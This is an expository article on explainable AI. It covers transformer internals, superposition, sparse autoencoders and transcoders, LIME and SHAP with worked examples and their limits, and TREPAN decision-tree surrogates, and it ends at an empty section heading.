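# Explaining AI decisions with sparse components and surrogate models

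## What it means to explain a model's decision

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rules the trained network follows. When it refuses a loan, labels a scan or picks the next word of a sentence, the people who built it can print every number involved and still not know why it produced that output rather than another. Research on this problem is called explainable AI or, when it concerns a network's internal workings, mechanistic interpretability.

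Research on explaining AI decisions often uses two strategies. One is to fit a simpler model that imitates the network, then interpret the simpler model instead. The other is to describe the network's internal numbers as combinations of components, only a few of which are active at a time.

### From a prompt to a prediction

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. The word "activation" also covers any other number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally for a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network computes new activations for each input.

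Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "He fished from the muddy bank of the", a competent model would probably continue with "river". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, often thousands long. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads and updates by adding to its numbers. At first, the numbers for "bank" contain nothing from the surrounding words, so they cannot distinguish a riverside from a financial institution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the same ambiguity to explain what the layers contribute.

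Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Each of the layer's several attention heads computes a weight for the current position and for each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. At "bank", a head that puts most of its weight on "fished" and "muddy" could add numbers that mark the riverside sense.

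The second addition comes from the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its neurons as pattern detectors. A neuron's input weights determine how strongly it activates on the current residual stream. Its output weights form a second list, which the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. With $n_u$ for the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ for its output list, the whole MLP comes to

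$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, w_u .$$

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the residual stream as a running sum, $r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$, where $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are what attention and the MLP add in layer $i$. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position, the second "the", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Any information about fishing has to reach that position first, and only attention can carry it there. The residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), which is why so many explanation methods read from it or from what the MLPs add to it.

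The heads and neurons in this example are invented. A model with this architecture could handle the prompt this way or in many other ways, and it is hard to find out which one a trained model uses.

### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

One obstacle is the number of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each neuron has an activation at every position, so the eight-token prompt produces nearly two million activations, not counting attention. Grouping the model into whole attention heads and MLPs reduces the total to 234 components. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, that components this large each play many unrelated roles.

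A computer could handle the large number of neurons in a model if each had one meaning, but many are polysemantic: they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a person would learn very little from seeing it activate.

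*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out in detail the best-known account of why this happens, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a network predicts text better when it can distinguish more concepts, and that there are far more useful concepts than neurons. Instead of using a separate neuron for each concept, the network can represent each one as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but if the directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, since activating one concept also produces faint false signals for others. Interference stays low when concepts are rare,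 because two concepts are then seldom active together. A passage about the Eiffel Tower, for example, seldom also involves quantum physics. A function like the ReLU can also cut off the faint false signals.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, two concepts stored in one number. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, and store only $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first concept is present and a negative $h$ means the second is, so two ReLUs can recover both. The scheme fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel to zero. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in 10,000. Without the ReLUs, even the best linear readout recovers only half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are.

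Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn such schemes when trained to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when they were rarely active, it stored more of them at overlapping angles. This shows that superposition can happen. However, the networks were tiny and the data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real models.

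The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, but it is often overstated. Beckmann and Queloz repeat a popular claim that 100 dimensions can hold 100,000 directions, all between 88 and 92 degrees apart. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues quote, rules this out because at least one pair among so many directions must be nearly 6 degrees away from perpendicular. Keeping every pair within 2 degrees would take many more than 100 dimensions.

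Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues imagine two concepts represented by perpendicular directions, turned 45 degrees away from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions don't overlap. The superposition hypothesis is still disputed, and so is the low opinion of neurons that went with it. Arora and colleagues challenge that opinion with experiments on open models, as do Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

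### Surrogates and sparse components

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate another model, so that people can study it instead. For the fishing prompt, one could delete words at random many times, record the probability of "river" each time, and fit a formula to the results. With made-up numbers, the formula might be 0.05, plus 0.50 if "fished" is present, plus 0.35 if "muddy" is present. This formula is easy to read, and it relates the model's inputs to its output without describing the neurons.

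The sparse-component approach examines the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to reconstruct those activations from a few active features. A feature is a learned unit with a direction in activation space and an activation on each input. If the training works, the thousands of activation values at the word "bank" are reduced to a short list of active features, which might include one for riversides and another for fishing.

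Transcoders belong to both approaches. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so that it can replace the MLP. It is a surrogate because people study it in place of the part of the model it imitates, and it is a sparse-component method because it makes its prediction from a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained them on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs in sparsity and readability. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, later wrote that the field had underestimated how large a change it was to move from SAEs, which model what the activations contain, to transcoders, which model a computation. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that there are more ways to be misled when modeling a computation.

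"Sparse" has three meanings in this literature. For a surrogate formula, it means that few coefficients are non-zero, as in the example, where only two of the eight words have non-zero coefficients. For an SAE or a transcoder, it means sparse activation, where only a few of many units are non-zero on any one input, and which few changes from input to input. The replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built has on the order of a hundred active features per token, out of hundreds of thousands to tens of millions depending on its size. The third meaning is weight sparsity, where most of a network's connection strengths are exactly zero, whatever the input. None of these implies another. A transcoder feature that is almost always inactive can have a non-zero connection to every number in the residual stream, and a network with very few connections can have all of its neurons active at once.

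### Same outputs, different steps

The obvious check on a surrogate is whether it gives the same answers as the original. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with those of the model it imitates, on a stated set of inputs. Where the output is a class, such as "approve" or "refuse", the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which both give the same class. Where the output is a number, it is R-squared:

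$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the original model's output on input $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's, and $\bar y$ is the average of the original's outputs. R-squared is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that always outputs the average, and below 0 for a surrogate with larger squared errors than that. If a network gives four applicants 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and the surrogate gives them 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the squared errors add up to 0.02 and the network's squared deviations from its average add up to 0.38, so R-squared is about 0.95. With a cut-off at 0.5, the agreement rate on the same four applicants is 100%.

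A high agreement rate can overstate how well a surrogate matches the original model. A surrogate that approves every applicant agrees 95% of the time with a network that approves 95% of them. The rate also depends on which inputs are tested. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with sparse features, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude uninteresting tokens, they tested only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text.

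A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still be wrong about how a model works, which Olah illustrates with sorting algorithms. Given the list 3, 2, 1, selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it to the front, which gives 1, 2, 3 after one swap. Bubble sort compares neighbours and swaps any pair that is out of order, so it goes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before reaching 1, 2, 3. The two programs give the same output for every list, so each is a surrogate for the other with an agreement rate of 100%, even though each is a wrong description of how the other works. Intervening reveals the difference, because if both programs are stopped after one swap, only selection sort has a sorted list.

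Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation's internal steps are the steps the original model takes. (Arora and colleagues use "faithfulness" alone for a different measure, how much of a model's behaviour survives when everything outside a chosen set of parts is held at its average.) Even an exact match in outputs does not guarantee it. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever error their sparse features leave, so that the outputs agree completely, but they note that the mechanisms may still differ. To test the explanation, they push a feature's activation up or down inside the original model and check whether the later activations and the output change as predicted. The changes mostly matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Shi and colleagues propose a similar standard, that an explanation should predict the results of interventions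 that were not used to fit it.

A transcoder can compute its output differently from the original model, but there is some reason to expect the difference to be small. It replaces one step at a time, and its output has to match the original's after each step. Olah remarks that two sorting programs forced to hold the same list after every operation would probably have to be the same program. He nevertheless constructs a small case in which a transcoder diverges, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another for transcoders whose features feed several layers.

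### What a person may ask of a decision

How much any of this matters depends on what somebody wants to know. At least four questions fit the fishing prompt:

- Which inputs mattered? An answer gives each word some share of the credit for "river".
- What would change the output? An answer is an edit, such as "borrowed" for "fished" and "central" for "muddy", after which "river" is no longer the likeliest next word.
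- What did the model represent? An answer might be that the activations at "bank" contained the riverside sense of the word.
- By what steps did it get there? An answer follows that information from "fished" and "muddy" to "bank" and on to the final position.

Different ways of explaining a decision can give different answers. The simplest test of an input's importance that Ferrando and colleagues describe is to delete a token and measure how far the probability of the output falls. But if "muddy" and "fished" are each enough to produce "river", deleting either word alone changes little, so both would appear unimportant even though deleting both would lower the probability much further. A researcher may also be able to tell from the activations at "bank" that the word has its riverside sense, even if no later layer uses that information. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

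Each question sets a different standard for an explanation. A surrogate that matches the model closely on edited versions of the prompt can be used to answer the questions about inputs and edits, even if it works nothing like the network. For the question about what the activations contain, Olah accepts features as a valid description if they explain the activations and each have one clear meaning, even if they are awkward for following the computation. Only the question about steps requires mechanistic faithfulness, which a high fidelity score does not establish.

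## LIME and SHAP: a simple formula fitted around one decision

LIME and SHAP explain a single decision by fitting a linear formula around it. This surrogate has one number for each input, like the earlier formula for "river". Fitting it requires only the model's outputs on altered inputs, so the methods work on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a program whose code is secret. A single decision is also easier to approximate than the whole model, because a curve that bends in many places can still be nearly straight over a short stretch.

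In papers on these methods, a "feature" is an input such as age or income, not a learned feature of a sparse autoencoder. A "feature attribution" is the resulting list of numbers.

### How LIME fits its formula

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, it goes through five steps:

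1. Describe the text as a row of switches, one per word, all of them on. For an image, each switch stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by turning off random sets of switches.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few of the switches.

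In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is its row of switches. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the formula matches the model near $x$. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how far "near" extends. $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the formula to $K$ words by making $\Omega$ infinite for any formula with more. Trying every set of $K$ words would take too long, so they choose the words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

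For tables of numbers, LIME can change the numbers themselves instead of switching them off, and each coefficient is then a slope.

The switches limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The label depends on the tone of the whole image, so a formula based on which patches are present can't explain it.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the method finds the inputs that matter by using small classifiers trained on book and DVD reviews. Each classifier used at most ten words for any one review, and those words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on models small enough to read, but people mostly want explanations of models too large to read.

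In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training images in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further images, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations for the same ten images, and answered the questions again.

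| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a likely cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the images twice without explanations. Snow also suits LIME well because it fills whole patches of an image.

LIME also exposed an unintended fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On separately collected web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up posts was 69.0% accurate on the web pages, though it did worse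 on the original test.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

LIME's weights are a reasonable guess about what should count as near. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used game theory to find weights with a firmer justification. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), is named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members.

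In one example, three men score 5, 4 and 0 points, and together they win as many dollars as the best score, which is $5. If they arrive one at a time and each man receives whatever his arrival adds to the winnings, the best scorer gets $5 when he comes before the man with 4 points and $1 when he comes after him. Averaged over all possible orders, the shares are $3, $2 and $0, which are the Shapley values.

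For a model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ inputs, input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what input $i$ adds when it joins $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

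Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division with three properties. Local accuracy requires the numbers, together with a starting value $\phi_0$, to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent input to receive zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its number does not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so defining $v$ requires choosing a replacement for the missing input, and the three properties do not determine that choice.

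The number of sets doubles with every input, from 4,096 for 12 inputs to more than a billion for 30. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose way of estimating the values, therefore turns the problem into a regression like LIME's:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_n} \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

If the sum includes every set, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) connects this to older work that summarises a complicated game by the closest game in which every player adds a fixed amount.

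The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP handles these two sets by requiring exactly that $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and that all the numbers add up to the model's output. With four inputs, sets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and sets of two get 0.125. Nearly empty sets thus count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME's weights keep falling with distance from the original input. In practice, KernelSHAP runs on a sample of the sets, which introduces random error.

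### A worked example

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6.

For LIME, perturb the two numbers by small random amounts $a$ and $b$. The output is

$$(2+a)(3+b) = 6 + 3a + 2b + ab .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are independent and symmetric around zero, the term $ab$ averages zero and has no correlation with either of them, so a linear formula cannot capture any of it. The best fit is $6 + 3a + 2b$, or in terms of the original inputs,

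$$g(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 6 .$$

At $(2.1, 3.1)$ this formula gives 6.5, close to the true product of 6.51, but at $(0, 0)$ it gives −6 when the true product is 0. Its R-squared falls as the perturbations get larger. If both have standard deviation $s$, R-squared is $13/(13 + s^2)$, which is 0.999 for $s = 0.1$ and 0.59 for $s = 3$.

For SHAP, we replace a missing input with a baseline value, here 0. The output is 6 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, because anything times zero is zero. Adding $x_1$ first contributes 0 and adding it second contributes 6, so its average contribution is 3. The same holds for $x_2$. KernelSHAP computes the same values differently. Its two infinite weights require $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 6$. The sets with one input have equal weights, so KernelSHAP then minimizes $\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2$, which gives $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 3$.

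The SHAP formula matches the model's output when both inputs are present and when both are missing. With only one present, it predicts 3, but the model outputs 0. Its R-squared over the four cases is 0.33.

LIME's values, 3 and 2, are slopes that describe the effect of small changes to each input. For example, raising $x_2$ by 1 raises the product by 2. SHAP's values, 3 and 3, show how much credit each input gets for the output being 6 instead of 0. Reading SHAP's second 3 as a slope would overstate the effect of changing $x_2$.

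Neither answer describes how the model works. Suppose one program multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly and another computes $\tfrac{1}{4}\big[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\big]$. Like the two sorting programs, they always give the same output, so LIME and KernelSHAP explain them identically, apart from sampling noise.

### Choices that change the answer

The kernel width often changes LIME's slopes, although it didn't in the product example. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who earns more than $50,000 and refuses everyone else, and an applicant earns $52,000. If the perturbed incomes are spread evenly within $1,000 of the applicant's income, the model approves them all and the slope is zero, so income seems irrelevant. If they are spread evenly within $10,000, the slope is 7.2 percentage points per $1,000, and within $40,000 it is 1.9.

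Weights also matter when LIME uses switches. An earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that LIME's weights and Shapley's divide non-linear effects quite differently. For the product, suppose LIME turns inputs off by setting them to 0, samples the four cases equally often, and gives a copy the weight $k$ if one input is off and $k^2$ if both are. Each input then gets the coefficient $6/(1+k)$, which is close to 3 for a very wide kernel and close to 6 for a very narrow one. With the wide kernel, the whole formula gives about 4.5 for the input being explained instead of the product's 6, so it lacks local accuracy.

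SHAP has no kernel width to set, but it does need a baseline, and the product is very sensitive to it:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit for $x_1 = 2$ | Credit for $x_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −4 | 6 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values. A refused applicant's score could likewise be compared with the average applicant's or with that of a typical person who got the loan, and the Shapley value of the same feature could even change sign between the two comparisons. Researchers often average over a sample of real people instead of using one baseline, but then the values depend on who is in the sample.

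When inputs are correlated, the credits also depend on how missing inputs are filled in. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and in the data the two are always equal and average zero. For a person with the value 2 on both, filling in the missing input independently gives $x_1$ a credit of 2 and $x_2$ a credit of 0. If $v(S)$ is instead the expected output given the known inputs, each gets a credit of 1, because anyone who knows $x_2$ also knows $x_1$. Half the credit then goes to an input the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this conditional way, then offer independence as an assumption that makes it easier to compute. The independent version credits only inputs the model uses, while the conditional version can also credit inputs that are correlated with them.

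Filling in inputs independently also creates combinations that never occur, such as a retired ten-year-old, and the model may behave differently on these artificial inputs than on real ones. LIME has the same weakness, which *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists alongside the difficulty of choosing a kernel width when there are many inputs and the random variation between runs.

### How well the formulas fit, and how much they move

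Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured LIME's fidelity on five datasets and three kinds of model. They drew 50,000 artificial points around each input and computed the root mean squared error between the model's probability and the formula's. On a neural network trained on wine data, the error was 0.06 at a kernel width of 0.1, 0.50 at LIME's default width of about 2.7, and 0.81 at a width of 4. The default is three quarters of the square root of the number of input features, which Shrestha and colleagues consider too wide to be truly local.

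An error of 0.50 is very poor, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and a formula that always outputs 0.5 can never have a larger error. LIME's default had an error above 0.50 in 4 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model, which is possible because a linear formula can go below 0 or above 1. But a wider kernel did not always increase the error. For one simple model of liver patients, the error was largest at a width of 0.3 and almost zero at 4.

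Straight lines caused only part of LIME's error. LIME also samples widely and then gives distant points little weight, so it may have few useful points nearby. LEMON fits a linear formula too, but draws its samples from the neighbourhood. On the wine network at the default width, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.50 for LIME. Shrestha and colleagues' method, which also lets the lines bend, reached 0.20. The test points came from the same nearby distribution as the training points for these two methods, which probably favoured both over LIME.

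*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) directly compares LIME and KernelSHAP on a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The forest was trained on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Across 120 people, LIME's formula had a median R-squared of 0.545 in the neighbourhood it was fitted to, so it typically did not account for almost half of the variation. KernelSHAP matched the model's output for each person almost perfectly, but only because its regression is constrained to do so.

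Patel also ran each method again with different random samples. Between the two runs, the rankings of the inputs had a median correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. Age's share of the total credit changed about five times as much under LIME as under KernelSHAP. Some of this gap may be because KernelSHAP tried 60,000 combinations (1,500 sets of inputs with 40 background people each), while LIME used 5,000 perturbed copies.

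Data preparation had a larger effect than rerunning KernelSHAP. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of one of three broad age bands and left the forest unchanged. Only 5.8% of people got a different prediction. For 94% of people, the prediction stayed the same but SHAP's number for age moved by more than it did in 95% of the reruns. With LIME, the same was true for 55%. LIME's median R-squared fell only from 0.545 to 0.544, so checking fidelity would not have revealed the change. These SHAP values were not mistakes, because the forest was now receiving different ages. But the sizes of the numbers depended on how an engineer stored the data, and so would any comparison between them.

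SHAP values also depend on which model is being explained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared accurate models trained on the same data and found that SHAP values varied about 21 times as much between models as between runs of KernelSHAP on one model. This disagreement is harmless when the question is why a particular model made a decision, since different models may use different inputs. But it means that an attribution describes one model and is a poor guide to what causes income or illness.

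Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated. If two inputs carry almost the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either, so a ranking that stays the same across models must be wrong about some of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete (placing every pair in order). Declaring such inputs tied avoids the conflict.

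### The impossibility theorem

Even Shapley values computed exactly, with an agreed baseline, can leave simple questions unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) studies methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

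They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Neural networks easily meet the condition. Two tiny networks with a single input show how this can happen:

$$f_A(x) = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad f_B(x) = 4\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 6\,\text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Both networks output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 2$. Since there is only one input, every complete method must give it an attribution of 2 in both cases. But around $x = 2$, the output of $f_A$ rises with $x$, while the output of $f_B$ falls twice as fast. An applicant who wants a higher score should therefore raise $x$ under $f_A$ and lower it under $f_B$, even though the attribution is the same. Suppose a rule answers "raise $x$" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 2. It is right with probability $p$ for $f_A$ and $1-p$ for $f_B$, so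 it cannot be right more than half the time for both.

The argument extends to models with many inputs because SHAP values are linear in the model. We can add to any model a function of one input that is zero near the decision in question but not at the baseline. Depending on the function we choose, this can change the input's SHAP value by any amount, while the model's behaviour near the decision stays the same. This works only if the class of models includes the altered model and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question.

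The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in such a class. It does not show that trained networks usually behave like $f_B$, and Shapley values still divide the difference from a baseline, as their definition requires. The theorem also does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to that difference. If LIME perturbs $x$ between 1.5 and 2.5, it finds a slope of 1 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$, which answers the applicant's question.

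LIME succeeds there because both networks happen to be straight in that range. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation narrows down a model's predictions on other inputs more than the original prediction already does. They prove that a model's slope at one point does so if there are limits on the slope and on how quickly it changes, but not if the slope can change arbitrarily fast. Exact SHAP values narrow down a decision tree's other predictions if the tree's depth is limited, but reveal nothing about them if it can be arbitrarily deep. If two inputs are always equal, SHAP can be uninformative even for much simpler functions. Such failures have led critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to reject after-the-fact explanations altogether. Günther and colleagues blame the complexity of the models instead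 of the explanation methods, and suggest publishing explanations with evidence of how stable the model is.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies more directly to Bilodeau and colleagues, arguing that their tests concern a whole neighbourhood, while a SHAP value describes only one point. SHAP values for every input would make the tests easy to answer. Near $x = 2$, for example, the value is $x$ for $f_A$ and $6 - 2x$ for $f_B$, so the slopes have opposite signs. This is a fair point about what SHAP values contain, but people usually receive only one explanation. Günther and colleagues also show that their negative results extend to any finite number of explanations when the model can be arbitrarily complex.

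*InstaSHAP* argues that SHAP's real weakness is in handling interactions between inputs, which those tests miss because they change one input at a time. The product $x_1 x_2$ has such an interaction, and the sum $1.5x_1 + x_2$ does not. Both equal 6 at $(2,3)$, and with a baseline of $(0,0)$, SHAP gives each input a value of 3 in both cases. But setting $x_1$ to zero would reduce the product to 0 and the sum only to 3.

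Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. A single run at $x = 2.1$ distinguishes the two networks, since $f_A$ gives 2.1 and $f_B$ gives 1.8. Repeated runs can also estimate how often small changes would reverse a decision. With 10,000 random small changes, the estimated share will be within about one percentage point of the true share 95% of the time, however complicated the model is. Showing that no small change would reverse the decision is much harder, because the changes that do might be too rare for any of the samples to include. Ruling them out just by running the model requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed to cover the neighbourhood grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

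## Decision trees and linear models that stand in for a whole network

A global surrogate is a single simple model, usually a decision tree or a linear formula, that imitates a network across all the inputs the network is likely to receive. A formula fitted around one decision may be useless for the next, but a bank could use a global surrogate to describe how its network treats applicants in general.

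### Growing a tree from a network

Making a global surrogate takes four steps:

1. Collect a set of inputs, which may or may not be the network's training data.
2. Run the network on them and record its outputs.
3. Train the simple model to predict those outputs, ignoring the true answers.
4. Measure how often the two agree on inputs kept out of step 3.

If the network refuses an applicant who would have repaid the loan, a good surrogate refuses that applicant too. Researchers also call this distillation.

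A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of questions, and each final branch, or leaf, gives a class. In trees trained on ordinary data, the later questions rest on few examples. Five even splits of 1,000 examples leave only about 31 in each branch. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoids this shortage by querying the network. If a branch contains people who rent and earn more than $50,000, TREPAN generates more examples that meet both conditions, and the network classifies them. The method considers at least 1,000 real and generated examples before choosing each split. It draws each remaining value independently, so, like LIME and SHAP, it can generate people who could not exist.

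TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. It expands the leaf $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. A split can be a condition such as "at least 2 of these 3 are true", which would take five ordinary yes-or-no splits.

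Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits and tested them on four datasets. C4.5 is a standard algorithm that grows a tree directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
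| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits and C4.5's averaged 155. Another algorithm that used "at least $m$ of $n$" splits but learned directly from the data was less accurate than TREPAN on every dataset, so the extra labels from the network probably helped.

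A tree can be nearly as accurate as a network and still make different decisions. On the promoters task, the tree's accuracy was only 3 points below the network's, but the two disagreed on 14.3% of examples. Because the task has two classes, either the tree or the network must be right whenever they disagree. Only the network was right on about 8.7% of examples, and only the tree on about 5.7%.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

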